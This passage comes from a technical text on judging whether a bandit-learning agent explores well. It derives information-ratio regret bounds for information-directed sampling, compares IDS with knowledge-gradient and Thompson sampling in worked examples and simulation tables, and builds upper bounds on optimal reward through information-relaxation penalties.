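If the integrals are too difficult, the auditor can draw many possible worlds from the agent's current beliefs, treat them as equally likely, and run the finite calculation on them. This works even without a formula for the beliefs, as long as the auditor can sample from them. The estimates are least reliable for arms that are seldom best. If an arm is best in one world in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 worlds contains only about ten from which to estimate the other arms' rewards when that arm is best.

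A cheaper substitute replaces the information gain with a variance. Let v(a) be the variance of arm a's expected reward across the possible answers to which arm is best. The unknown arm in the known-standard problem has an expected reward of 0.75 when it is best and 0.25 when it isn't, around an average of 0.35, so

v = 0.2 × 0.40² + 0.8 × 0.10² = 0.04.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the information gain g is always at least 2v. Here that gives 0.080, close to the exact 0.085. An auditor can therefore use 2v in place of g. Doing so can only overstate the ratio, so any guarantee calculated from it is weaker but still true.

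The same isn't true of numbers that a language model supplies. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) suggests prompting one model to score each action's expected regret and another to score its information gain. That may produce a useful agent, but the guarantee below requires the true values under a stated prior.

### The regret bound and its proof

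The information ratio matters to an auditor because it limits total regret. Let H₁ be the entropy of the best arm at the start, T the number of pulls, and Ψ̄ the average expected ratio over those pulls. Then any policy satisfies

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\bar\Psi\,H_1\,T}.$$

The proof takes three steps. By the definition of the ratio, the regret in period t is Δ_t = √Ψ_t × √g_t. Adding up the periods and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products, gives

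$$E\sum_t\Delta_t=E\sum_t\sqrt{\Psi_t}\sqrt{g_t}\;\le\;\sqrt{E\sum_t\Psi_t}\;\sqrt{E\sum_t g_t}.$$

The first sum on the right is T times the average ratio. The second is the total expected decrease in entropy, which is at most H₁ because entropy starts at H₁ and can't go below zero.

An agent can learn only a limited amount about which arm is best, so if it incurs regret only in exchange for that information, it must eventually stop incurring regret. If it keeps pulling an arm that has already proved bad, it loses reward and learns almost nothing, which raises both its information ratio and the regret bound.

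If the ratio never exceeds λ, regret is at most √(λH₁T). Russo and Van Roy give upper bounds on the ratio for IDS when possible rewards differ by at most 1.

| Problem | Ceiling on IDS's ratio |
|---|---|
| K arms, no further assumptions | K/2 |
| Expected rewards linear in d features of the arms | d/2 |
| Every pull shows what all the arms would have paid | 1/2 |

The linear case covers many problems with correlated arms. For 30 arms described by five features, the upper bound on the information ratio drops from 15 to 2.5, because pulling one arm also provides information about the others.

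The upper bound of K/2 comes from analyzing Thompson sampling, which pulls arm a with probability α(a), the probability that a is the best arm. Its expected regret is the sum over arms of α(a) times how much arm a's expected reward would rise if the agent learned that a was best. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the square of that sum is at most K times the average of v(a) under Thompson sampling. Since v is at most half the information gain, Thompson sampling's ratio is at most K/2, and IDS's ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's.

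### Turning the bound into a flag

The Bayes-optimal policy has no more regret than IDS, and IDS has no more than its guarantee. Therefore

$$\text{shortfall of the agent}\;\ge\;\text{regret of the agent}-\sqrt{\lambda H_1T}.$$

Over 1,000 pulls of the known-standard problem, an agent that never explores has a regret of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. With two arms, the ceiling on the information ratio is 1, so IDS's regret is at most √(1 × 0.500 × 1,000) = 22.4. The agent's shortfall is therefore at least 27.6. This lower bound is higher than the 15.4 obtained from the two-successes rule and lower than the 47.8 from the more patient plan. Unlike those bounds, it can be calculated from the prior, the horizon and the number of arms, without devising a good rule for this particular problem.

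At shorter horizons the test finds nothing. The agent's regret grows in proportion to T, while the guarantee grows with its square root. If the agent loses r per pull, its regret exceeds the guarantee only when

$$T>\frac{\lambda H_1}{r^2}.$$

For the agent that never explores, this is 0.500/0.0025 = 200 pulls. The test cannot flag the agent up to that point, even though exploring is worthwhile from 10 pulls onwards. The test can flag too much exploration sooner. An agent that always pulls the unknown arm loses 0.20 per pull, so the test can flag it from 13 pulls.

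An auditor can get a tighter ceiling on the information ratio by deriving one for the specific problem. In the known-standard problem, v = p(1 − p)/4, where p is the chance of a good arm. Replacing the information gain with 2v limits IDS's ratio to (1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)) when p is below 1/3 and to (1 − p)/(8p) otherwise. Both limits are at most 1/2 in those ranges. Halving the ceiling lowers the guarantee over 1,000 pulls to 15.8, raises the minimum shortfall to 34.2, and lets the test work from 101 pulls instead of 201.

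The guarantee gets looser with more arms. For ten success-or-failure arms with uniform priors, the information ratio is at most 5 and the initial entropy is ln 10 = 2.303, so IDS's regret over 1,000 pulls is at most 107. This bound is still low enough to show that an agent explores badly if it settles on one arm without trying the others. Such an agent loses 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.409 per pull, so its shortfall is at least 302. UCB1, a standard upper-confidence-bound rule, had an average regret of 130.7 in Russo and Van Roy's simulations of this problem, so the shortfall implied by the bound is only about 23 or more. IDS's regret averaged 18.0 in the same simulations, so UCB1's shortfall is at least about 113. An auditor who can simulate IDS should therefore use its simulated regret and keep the formula for cases where simulation is too slow.

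*A Bit Better?* (Devraj, Van Roy and Xu, 2021) lists an alternative guarantee of √(2KT) for Thompson sampling, based on a different measure of entropy. When all arms are equally likely to be best, this guarantee is lower than IDS's if there are at least 55 arms. Since either policy can serve as the comparison, the auditor may use whichever guarantee is smaller. Neither guarantee is much help when there are very many options. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) points out that the entropy bound is loose when the unknown facts have many possible values, because identifying the exact value takes a lot of information. An agent may need only a rough answer to earn nearly as much.

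Like any minimum shortfall, this one holds only on average over the prior, and only if the prior and horizon are right. If rewards span a range of B instead of 1, the guarantee is B times as large. To estimate the agent's average regret, the auditor can run the agent on many problems drawn from the prior, add up Δ(a) for the arms it pulled given its beliefs at the time, and average the totals. This has the same expected value as comparing actual rewards, but leaves out the noise in individual payouts. The beliefs of the agent that never explores don't change, so its Δ(a) is exactly 0.05 on every pull in every run.

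### Why a high ratio in one period is not a flag

The theorem gives an upper bound on regret, so it guarantees low regret when the ratio is low but doesn't imply high regret when the ratio is high. It therefore doesn't justify skipping the totals and flagging any choice whose ratio is well above the one IDS would have achieved.

At the start of the known-standard problem, the Bayes-optimal agent has a higher information ratio than IDS at every horizon. With nine pulls or fewer, it takes the known arm and its ratio is infinite. With ten or more, it takes the unknown arm with certainty and its ratio is 0.470, compared with 0.352 for IDS. An auditor who treated the smallest ratio as correct would therefore flag the optimal agent at every horizon.

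Part of the reason is that the bound depends on the average ratio over all periods, and a choice that raises the ratio now can lower it later. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) explains that minimising the whole sum looks complex because the agent would have to consider how the periods affect one another. IDS avoids this by treating each period separately.

A pull can be useful even when its information gain is zero. Suppose arms B and C are equally likely to be best, and arm A never is. If B is best, A's results are like fair coin tosses. If C is best, A either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. One pull of A succeeds half the time in both cases, so it gives no information about which arm is best. Two pulls have a gain of 0.216 nats, because two different results prove that B is best and two matching results raise the chance of C to 2/3. *In-Context Learning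 for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a more extreme example, for an agent whose only task is to identify the best arm. Two samples of one arm identify the best arm with certainty, yet the first sample has no expected information gain, while a sample of any other arm has some.

In some problems, too, no policy can keep its ratio low throughout. Devraj and colleagues study a problem with K arms, one of which is slightly better than the rest and is equally likely to be any of them. They prove that some versions of this problem have a period in which no policy can get its ratio below K/20, so with 100 arms a ratio of at least 5 may be unavoidable. In their simulations, IDS's ratio began close to its upper bound and fell steadily as the agent learned.

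The choice of ratio is partly a convention. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) describes a family of ratios with adjustable exponents, together with a version of the bound for discounted rewards. One member of the family divides the cube of regret by the square of information. Without discounting, it would make the agent in the known-standard problem explore at first with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Lattimore and György consider dividing the cube of regret by information alone, for problems in which regret grows faster than the square root of time. That version would lower the probability to 1/6. Exploring more or less often than standard IDS therefore does not by itself show that an agent has made a mistake.

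To flag an agent for gathering too little information, an auditor would need a lower bound on regret. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) proves that if an agent collects at most R bits about the best of K arms over T pulls, its regret is at least of the order of √(TK log K / R), and that with no information its regret grows in proportion to T. But these results are for the worst possible prior, and the first holds only up to an unspecified constant. They don't apply to an agent with a particular prior and a short horizon, such as one that rightly never explores over nine pulls of the known-standard problem.

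## When information-directed sampling departs from Bayes-optimal behaviour

Information-directed sampling (IDS) does not account for how many pulls remain, so it explores too much when few remain and too little when many do. Russo and Van Roy deliberately accepted this because they had long horizons in mind. Early in a long problem, the optimal choice for a given belief hardly changes from one period to the next.

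### The cost of ignoring the horizon

In the known-standard problem, IDS pulls the unknown arm first with probability 1/3, whether two pulls remain or a thousand. With two pulls left, exploring can only lower expected reward, because even after a success the known arm would have the higher expected reward on the last pull. IDS loses more on that last pull, because it always pulls the unknown arm again after a success and does so with probability 1/11 after a failure. Its expected loss over the two pulls is 0.092.

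The table compares IDS with an agent that never explores, which is also how the knowledge gradient (KG) behaves in this problem.

| Pulls in total | Shortfall of IDS | Shortfall of never exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.157 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.161 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | below 4.4 | 47.8 to 50 |

IDS earns more than the agent that never explores from 19 pulls onward. The last row treats the lead of successes over failures as a random walk. Over 1,000 pulls, IDS pulls the known arm at most 38.2 times on average if the unknown arm is good, and pulls the unknown arm at most 12.1 times if it is bad. Each of these mistakes adds 0.25 to the regret, so the regret is at most 0.2 × 38.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 12.1 × 0.25 = 4.33, and the shortfall is smaller still. IDS therefore avoids a very large loss at long horizons, at the risk of a small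 one at short horizons.

At long horizons, the remaining error of IDS is that it explores too late. The optimal agent explores immediately or never, whereas IDS pulls the known arm twice on average before first trying the other arm. If that try fails, IDS waits another ten pulls on average before trying again, while the optimal agent would try again immediately with hundreds of pulls left.

Suppose the arm with the lowest expected regret, Δ, reveals nothing, and the only informative arm has an expected regret of more than 2Δ. IDS then pulls the informative arm with the probability that raises its expected regret for that pull from Δ to 2Δ. In the known-standard problem, the increase is from 0.05 to 0.10. The increase doesn't depend on the horizon or on how much information the arm reveals, so IDS incurs the extra Δ even when no later pull can use the information.

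The excess can disappear when the agent also learns from the arm it prefers. Suppose two success-or-failure arms have uniform priors, and the first pull, of arm A, succeeds. Arm A then has an expected regret of 0.083 and an information gain of 0.031 nats, while arm B has an expected regret of 0.25 and a gain of 0.065 nats. IDS stays with A because B's extra information does not justify its extra regret. If the first pull fails, IDS switches to B, which then has lower regret and higher gain. Checking every possible record shows that IDS is exactly Bayes-optimal in this problem for horizons of up to three pulls.

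An auditor should therefore be most careful with IDS when the safe option gives the agent no information. An agent that keeps choosing that option has an infinite information ratio even at horizons where the choice is right, so the ratio can't show that the agent explores too little.

Russo and Van Roy suggest that designers could make IDS explore less as time runs out, but leave the details to later work. They do describe an adjustable version, which minimises

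$$\Delta(\pi)^2-\lambda\,g(\pi),$$

where λ sets the price the agent will pay for information. At the start of the known-standard problem, the agent never explores if λ is below 0.176 and always explores if it is above 0.705. A designer could lower λ as the end approaches. The regret guarantee requires λ to be at least as high as the ratio IDS itself achieves, 0.352 at the start, so a designer who goes lower gives up the guarantee.

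### Information that is worth little

IDS also measures information without accounting for how much reward depends on it. Suppose arms A and B succeed with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Arm C never gives a reward, but one pull of it reveals the better arm. C's information gain is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. It would be the same if the two success rates were 0.9 and 0.1, although knowing the better arm would then add 0.4 to the expected reward per pull instead of 0.01.

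Pulling C gives up 0.50 in reward, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 50 pulls follow. IDS pulls C with probability 0.019 regardless of how many pulls remain. With ten pulls left, each pull of C loses 0.50 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.41. KG handles this case better because it measures information in units of reward. It values C at 0.01 per later pull and chooses it only when more than 51 pulls will follow.

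The loss is small because IDS rarely pulls C. With ten pulls left, the expected loss from the next choice is about 0.008. When two arms are nearly equal, picking the wrong one causes little regret, and IDS weighs that regret against the information. The near-tie weakens the regret guarantee more than it worsens the agent's behaviour. Devraj and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 arms, where one succeeds with probability 0.505 and the rest with probability 0.5. Over 1,000 pulls, no agent can have a regret above 5, because each pull loses at most 0.005. The entropy guarantee for IDS is √(50 × 4.605 × 1,000) = 480, so an auditor who relied on it could never flag an agent on this problem.

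Changing the entropy formula in IDS makes little difference to the agent's performance. Devraj and colleagues compared standard IDS with a version based on Tsallis entropy, which has a better theoretical guarantee when there are many arms. In problems with 40 to 100 arms, some run for about two million periods, both versions beat Thompson sampling, and the difference between them was within statistical error.

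### Aiming for a good enough arm

A more promising remedy is to change what the agent tries to learn, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* calls the learning target. Identifying a complex environment exactly might require unlimited information, but the agent can choose a target that requires only a limited amount.

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) proposes that an agent look for a satisficing action, which is nearly optimal but takes less information to find. The paper applies this idea to Thompson sampling, proves a general bound on discounted regret, and shows that the advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily large.

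Suppose a bandit problem has a million arms whose average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals an arm's average exactly. The best arm is almost certainly one the agent hasn't tried, so Thompson sampling keeps picking new arms and loses about 0.5 per pull, or 500 over 1,000 pulls. An agent that sticks with the first arm it finds above 0.968 needs about 32 tries, and its total loss, including the small loss on every later pull, is about 31. IDS falls between the two. Once it has found an arm that averages 0.97, it still has about a 6 per cent chance of trying a new one on each pull, including the last.

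The designer must still decide how exact the target should be. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, approach this choice through rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much information a description needs if it may contain some error. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) continues that line of work. For an agent, the error is lost reward. If the tolerated loss per pull is D, the least information that any target requires is

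$$R(D)=\min\; I(\text{world};\text{target})\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[\text{loss per pull}]\le D,$$

where I is the mutual information.

In the known-standard problem, choosing the wrong arm always costs 0.25, so a tolerated loss of D allows an error probability of D/0.25. The standard formula for a yes-or-no question then gives

$$R(D)=h(0.2)-h(D/0.25),\qquad 0\le D\le 0.05,$$

where h(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. Identifying the better arm exactly takes 0.500 nats. Tolerating a loss of 0.01 per pull lowers this to 0.332, and tolerating 0.05 lowers it to zero, because always pulling the known arm is then good enough.

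Satisficing brings the horizon back into the calculation because the right tolerance depends on it. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent never explores, which is correct with nine pulls left but loses at least 47.8 in reward with 1,000. An auditor who uses a satisficing version of IDS therefore has to justify its tolerance before calling an agent's exploration excessive.

### Searches that need several observations

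The strongest case for IDS over KG comes from problems in which no single observation is enough to change the decision. Both methods succeed on the earlier example of a revealing arm, whose reward identifies the winner among the others; only Thompson sampling and UCB fail. With ten ordinary arms, KG assigns the revealing arm a value of 0.854 and any other arm less than 0.1, so it pulls the revealing arm first, as IDS does.

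KG fails when the agent needs several tests to find the answer. In a search problem from Russo and Van Roy, exactly one of d items is the winner, and the agent may test any group of items. Testing a group of k items gives a reward of 1/k if the group contains the winner and 0 otherwise, so testing the winner alone gives 1. The agent can also take a safe option that always gives 1/2.

Every group drawn from the remaining candidates has the same expected reward, so information-directed sampling (IDS) tests the group that gives the most information, which is half of them. It finds the winner among d candidates in log₂ d steps. The knowledge gradient (KG) assigns value to a test only if the result could identify the winner at once, because after any other result the safe option would still look best. KG therefore checks candidates one by one, and the number of tests grows in proportion to d.

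With 64 items, IDS needs six tests and has a regret of about 5.0. KG makes 31.5 failed tests on average, each of which loses 1. At shorter horizons, KG doesn't search, because its score for a single item exceeds the safe option's only when at least 64 pulls remain. With 62 pulls left, it takes the safe option every time and earns 31, while six halving tests followed by repeated pulls of the winner would earn 57 on average. KG's shortfall is therefore at least 26.

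The same problem also shows that IDS can perform poorly when the horizon is short. Halving beats the safe option only when the horizon is at least 11 pulls, but IDS starts halving at every horizon. With five pulls left, it uses all five on tests, which earn 0.48 in total on average, and runs out of pulls before it can identify the winner. The safe option would have earned 2.5.

Russo and Van Roy give a more practical version, in which a shop displays a few products at a time to a customer of unknown type. If there are 60 types and room for six products, IDS displays products for six different types and needs at most ten rounds to identify the customer's type, provided customers reliably choose the product that suits them. Thompson sampling and UCB fill the display with products for a single type, because that display would be best if the customer were of that type, and may need about 60 rounds.

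### What the simulations measure

Russo and Van Roy also tested IDS on an ordinary bandit problem with ten independent success-or-failure arms, uniform priors and 1,000 periods. The table shows the regret of five policies. KG(\*) is the version of KG that values several observations of an arm together. Bayes UCB ranks each arm by an optimistic estimate taken from the agent's beliefs, and the estimate becomes more optimistic over time.

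| Policy | Mean regret | Standard error | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 35.6 | 51.9 |
| KG(\*) | 18.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 46.9 | 76.6 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 20.1 | 40.5 | 47.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 0.3 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 46.4 | 53.9 |
| KG | 51.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 11.9 | 159.0 | 204.2 |

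(The paper's text gives 1,000 runs and its table 2,000. The KG(\*) figures come from an approximate calculation, since the exact one was too slow.)

KG has a lower median regret than IDS but nearly three times the mean. In most runs it settles early on a good arm and avoids the regret that more exploring would add. In the worst tenth of runs it settles on a poor arm, and its regret exceeds 159. An auditor who saw only a few runs could easily conclude that KG was the better policy. IDS and KG(\*) have almost the same mean regret, with a difference well within the sampling error.

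Each of these figures includes the regret that the Bayes-optimal policy would also incur, so none of them measures the distance from Bayes-optimal behaviour. That shared regret cancels when we compare two policies. KG's shortfall from Bayes-optimal is therefore about 33 more than that of IDS, and Thompson sampling's is about 10 more. The shortfall of IDS itself could be anywhere from zero to nearly 18. The simulation would support flagging KG or Thompson sampling, but it can't show that IDS explores correctly.

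Russo and Van Roy did not compute the optimal policy, which they consider intractable for this problem, but it can be computed for smaller ones. Lattimore compared a finite-horizon version of the Gittins index with the exact Bayesian policy and found their behaviour almost indistinguishable for two arms and small horizons. Jacko did exact calculations for two arms with horizons in the thousands. Running IDS against such a solution would directly measure how far it falls short of optimal, but neither Lattimore nor Jacko reports this.

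Other tests by Russo and Van Roy give some idea of how much ignoring the horizon hurts performance. They compared KG, to which they gave the horizon, with a version of IDS that reduces computation by replacing the information gain with a variance. The first problem had ten independent arms with normal rewards. The second had 30 arms whose rewards depended on five shared features.

| Periods | Independent arms: IDS | Independent arms: KG | Shared features: IDS | Shared features: KG |
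|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 21.1 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 19.0 |
| 100 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 23.3 | 24.1 |
| 500 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 34.7 | 43.0 |
| 1,000 | 58.3 | 62.9 | | |
| 2,000 | 68.4 | 80.0 | | |

At short horizons, IDS has at most about 8 per cent more regret than KG. Every arm in these problems is informative, so the result fits the earlier calculation in which IDS did no harm with two uncertain arms. The crossover point for independent arms is uncertain. In a separate 1,000-period run of the independent-arm problem, KG's mean regret was 65.5, with a standard error of 2.9.

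### Optimal in the long run

Some versions of IDS are provably optimal in a sense that an auditor should not confuse with Bayes-optimality. In *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020) study linear bandits, where each arm's expected reward is a known combination of a few unknown numbers. They hold those numbers fixed and let the number of periods n go to infinity. Any policy that eventually learns in every such problem must have a regret of at least about c\* ln n, where c\* is the smallest total regret from a set of pulls that would rule out every arm but the best. Their version of IDS achieves this minimum.

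One of their examples illustrates the theorem. The problem has two unknown numbers, whose true values are 1 and 0. Arm 1's average reward is the first number and arm 3's is the second. Arm 2's is 0.99 times the first plus 0.02 times the second, which makes it only 0.01 worse than arm 1. To confirm that arm 1 is better, the agent must measure the second number accurately. Arm 3 measures it directly but loses 1 unit of reward per pull relative to arm 1, while arm 2 barely depends on it. With a noise variance of 1, the agent loses about 8 ln n in total if it uses arm 3 and about 200 ln n if it uses arm 2. Thompson sampling and UCB soon abandon arm 3 because it can't be the best, so they rely on arm 2 and lose more reward.

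The theorem is little help in judging a recorded agent with a few hundred choices. The terms it ignores can grow exponentially as the gap between the best arms shrinks, so they may dominate for a very long time. The algorithm also doesn't use the horizon. It stops exploring when its evidence passes a threshold that rises with the number of periods already played.

Kirschner and colleagues report that their standard version of information-directed sampling sometimes explores too much in finite time. They trace this to an optimistic term they added to the information gain to get a worst-case guarantee, and they show that they need to add it for only one arm in each period. On 100 random problems with six arms, the corrected version performed about as well as a UCB rule, and the standard version did somewhat worse.

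Russo and Van Roy left open whether the original Bayesian IDS also reaches the minimum. They ran it for 10,000 periods on three arms with success rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the results suggested that it does.

### Information that arrives late

The usual information ratio counts only what the agent learns from its next observation. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* contrasts coin tossing, where an action affects only the next result, with dialogue, where an early question can affect the rest of the conversation. In tasks like dialogue, the useful observation may come several steps after the action that made it possible.

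Suppose one of two arms has a mean reward of 0.75 and the other 0.25, but the agent doesn't know which is which and never sees its rewards. It can identify the better arm only by running a test for three periods in a row, which earns no reward and gives its result at the end. The first period of the test yields no information, and neither does pulling either arm, so every option has an infinite information ratio. If the agent breaks this tie by choosing the option with the lowest expected regret, it never starts the test and incurs an expected regret of 0.25 per period indefinitely. KG also never starts the test, because the first period of the test can't improve the next decision.

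The remedy is to score a plan that lasts several periods. If a plan lasts τ periods, has an average regret of Δ̄ per period and yields a total information gain of G, its multi-step ratio is

$$\Psi_\tau=\frac{\bar\Delta^{\,2}}{G/\tau}.$$

For the test, this is 0.75² ÷ (0.693/3) = 2.43. The regret guarantee still holds. If every plan the agent follows has a ratio of at most λ, one plan's total regret is at most √(λτG). Adding up the T/τ plans and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as before gives

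$$\text{regret}\le\sqrt{\lambda\tau}\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{\tau}}\,\sqrt{H_1}=\sqrt{\lambda H_1T},$$

where H₁ is the initial entropy. Over 1,000 periods the guarantee is 41. An agent that takes the test immediately has a regret of only 2.25, compared with 250 for one that never takes it.

Looking further ahead does not make IDS account for the horizon. The test earns 1.5 less than three pulls of A or B and raises the reward in each later period by 0.25, so it is worthwhile only with at least ten periods left. A three-period version of IDS would start the test with probability 1/2 even with three periods left, when the result would arrive too late to use.

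The auditor must also know how long a plan needs to be, because a two-period ratio would still leave out the value of the three-period test. Longer plans soon become too numerous to check one by one. With three actions, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten.

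## Upper bounds on what exploration could have gained

A comparison policy can prove that an agent lost at least a certain amount of reward. It can't prove that the agent lost little, because some policy the auditor never tried might do far better. That requires an upper bound U on what the Bayes-optimal policy earns. If V^π is the reward of any comparison policy, then

$$V^{\pi}-V^{\text{agent}}\;\le\;\text{shortfall}\;\le\;U-V^{\text{agent}}.$$

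Upper bounds also let an auditor flag a single exploratory pull as excessive, using the sound test for single actions described earlier.

The lecture notes *Benchmarking & Information Relaxation* (Jiang, El Shar and Lai, 2018) describe a common substitute, where researchers test a method on a problem small enough to solve and hope the result carries over. An upper bound instead applies to the problem the agent actually faced.

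### The value of perfect information

The simplest upper bound comes from imagining that the agent learns every arm's true average before it chooses. Write θ_i for arm i's true average and μ_i for its expected reward under current beliefs. The value of perfect information is

$$\mathrm{VPI}=E\big[\max_i\theta_i\big]-\max_i\mu_i .$$

No amount of sampling can be worth more than knowing the true averages, since an agent that knows them has nothing left to learn about them. The calculation takes little compute, even with many correlated arms. The auditor draws possible sets of true averages from the agent's beliefs, records the highest average in each set, and takes the mean of those highest values.

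In the earlier stopping example, the known arm has an expected reward of 0.5 and the unknown arm has a uniform prior. The unknown arm is better half the time, and its expected reward in those cases averages 0.75. An agent that knew the unknown arm's expected reward would earn ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625 on average, so perfect information is worth 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. An agent that pays more than 0.125 for an observation has made a mistake, whatever it planned to do next. At a price of 0.10, this test can't show that buying is a mistake, although the optimal agent wouldn't buy.

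In a bandit problem, the exploratory pull itself costs reward. In the known-standard problem, the first pull of the unknown arm gives up 0.15, and perfect information would add 0.05 to each later pull. With n pulls left, exploring therefore gains at most

$$-0.15+0.05\,(n-1).$$

This bound is zero or negative with four pulls or fewer, so exploring cannot gain anything. With 1,000 pulls, the bound is 49.8. The patient plan described earlier gains at least 47.8, so an agent that never explores has a shortfall of between 47.8 and 49.8.

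Regret is a perfect-information bound on the shortfall. Balseiro and Brown (2019) note in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality* that perfect information is often quite valuable, which weakens bounds based on it. In the known-standard problem, exploring is a mistake at every horizon from five to nine pulls, but the bound is too weak to show this.

### Charging for advance knowledge

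A tighter bound comes from letting an imaginary agent base its choices on future outcomes as well as what it has already seen, and penalizing it for using that extra information. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) developed this as a general method in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*.

The penalty must average zero for any agent that doesn't look ahead. The argument then takes two steps:

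1. The Bayes-optimal policy doesn't look ahead, so it still earns V\* on average after penalties.
2. The imaginary agent could copy that policy. It picks the best sequence of actions for each possible future, so its average is at least V\*.

To compute the bound, an auditor simulates many futures, finds the best penalized sequence in each, and averages the results.

With one pull left in the known-standard problem and no penalty, the imaginary agent sees both arms' next results and earns 1 whenever either arm would give a reward, which happens with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.675. If the penalty is the actual reward minus the arm's true average, the agent is left with the true average and the bound falls to 0.55. If the penalty is instead the actual reward minus the arm's expected reward under current beliefs, the bound falls to 0.5, which is the exact value.

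With more pulls, the ideal penalty removes the luck in both the immediate reward and the result's effect on the value of the remaining pulls. This makes the bound exact, but calculating the penalty requires V\*, so in practice the auditor has to approximate it.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on inventory control with unknown, changing demand and on valuing financial options. They report tight bounds for relatively little extra computation. The auditor must still solve each simulated future exactly, because poor solutions would lower the average, which might then no longer be an upper bound. For problems with a convex structure, *Information relaxations, duality, and convex stochastic dynamic programs* constructs penalties that turn each future into a deterministic convex optimization problem, which standard software solves reliably.

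### Four penalties for bandit problems

In *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, Min, Maglaras and Moallemi apply the method to independent arms and a fixed number of pulls. Their imaginary agent always knows every future reward. The penalties differ in what they let it keep from a pull:

- **True average.** It receives the arm's true average reward, which gives the perfect-information bound.
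- **Final estimate.** It receives the estimate it would hold after seeing all but one of the rewards the arm could give over the horizon. This is less than perfect knowledge because a finite number of pulls can't reveal the true average.
- **Running estimate.** It receives the estimate based only on the pulls it has made so far, so it has to pull a promising arm several times before being paid at the higher rate.
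- **Running estimate with a charge for good news.** It also pays for any result that raises the perfect-information value of the remaining pulls, and receives a credit for any result that lowers it.

Each of the first three bounds is provably at least as tight as the one before it, and in the paper's simulations the fourth was tighter still. Another test of the bounds used two success-or-failure arms with uniform priors and 200 pulls, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The Bayes-optimal policy earns 131.09. In the table, K is the number of arms and T the number of pulls.

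| Penalty | Upper bound | Excess over the optimum | Steps per simulated future, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 133.22 | 2.13 | K |
| Final estimate | 133.13 | 2.04 | K to KT |
| Running estimate | 132.32 | 1.23 | KT² |
| With a charge for good news | 131.79 | 0.70 | KT^K |

The fourth bound removes about two-thirds of the excess, but the computation it needs grows so quickly with the number of arms that the researchers didn't run it with ten. It needs fewer simulated futures than the others because its penalty is close to the ideal one, which cancels most of the luck. Its standard error was 0.008, compared with about 0.33 for the others. An auditor who estimates any of these bounds by simulation should add a margin for sampling error.

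To judge a single pull, the auditor adds its expected reward to the average of the upper bounds after each possible result. For a first pull of the unknown arm in the known-standard problem, this gives the following limits on what exploring could gain over staying with the known arm.

| Bound | Largest possible gain with 8 pulls left | Rules out exploring up to |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.20 | 4 pulls |
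| Final estimate | 0.10 | 6 pulls |
| Running estimate | −0.02 | 8 pulls |
| Exact answer | −0.04 | 9 pulls |

With six pulls left, for example, the agent could make at most five observations of the unknown arm before its last pull. Choosing the better-looking arm after five observations gains 0.0285 per pull on average. Even if the agent had all five observations before the second pull, it would gain only 0.143 in total over the five later pulls, less than the 0.15 it gives up on the first pull. An auditor using the running-estimate bound could correctly flag an exploratory first pull at any horizon up to eight, and would miss only the one at a horizon of nine.

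In the experiment with two arms, information-directed sampling (IDS) had a regret of 2.43, compared with 2.24 for the Bayes-optimal policy, so it fell short of optimal by about 0.19 successes in 200 pulls. Thompson sampling fell short by about 1.2. Without the exact solution, the tightest upper bound would have shown only that the shortfall of IDS was at most about 0.9, and its regret alone would have shown only that the shortfall was at most 2.43.

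The exact answer can't feasibly be computed for ten such arms and 500 pulls. The running-estimate bound was 3.8 below the perfect-information bound, so at least 3.8 of any agent's regret was unavoidable. IDS had a regret of 14.67, so it fell short of the best possible policy by at most about 10.9. Another policy had a regret of 13.62, so the shortfall was at least about 1.

IDS did worse in a problem where the noise differed widely between arms. The problem had five arms with normal rewards, and the standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0.1 to 10. Over 500 pulls, any agent would have a regret of at least 38.5. The best policy tested had a regret of 72.43, so more than half of its regret was unavoidable. That policy earned 94 per cent of the running-estimate bound but only 88 per cent of the perfect-information bound. IDS had a regret of 94.63, between about 22 and 56 more than the best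 possible policy would have.

Each penalty also defines a policy. The agent samples one future from its current beliefs, finds the best penalized sequence of actions, and takes the first action. With the true-average penalty, this is Thompson sampling. With the final-estimate penalty, the agent simulates only the observations it can still make before the last pull, so it explores less as the end approaches and takes the arm it estimates to be best on the last pull. In the experiment with two arms, this lowered regret from 3.45 to 3.17. The auditor can use these policies for the lower bound and the penalties for the upper bound.

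### Optimistic Gittins indices

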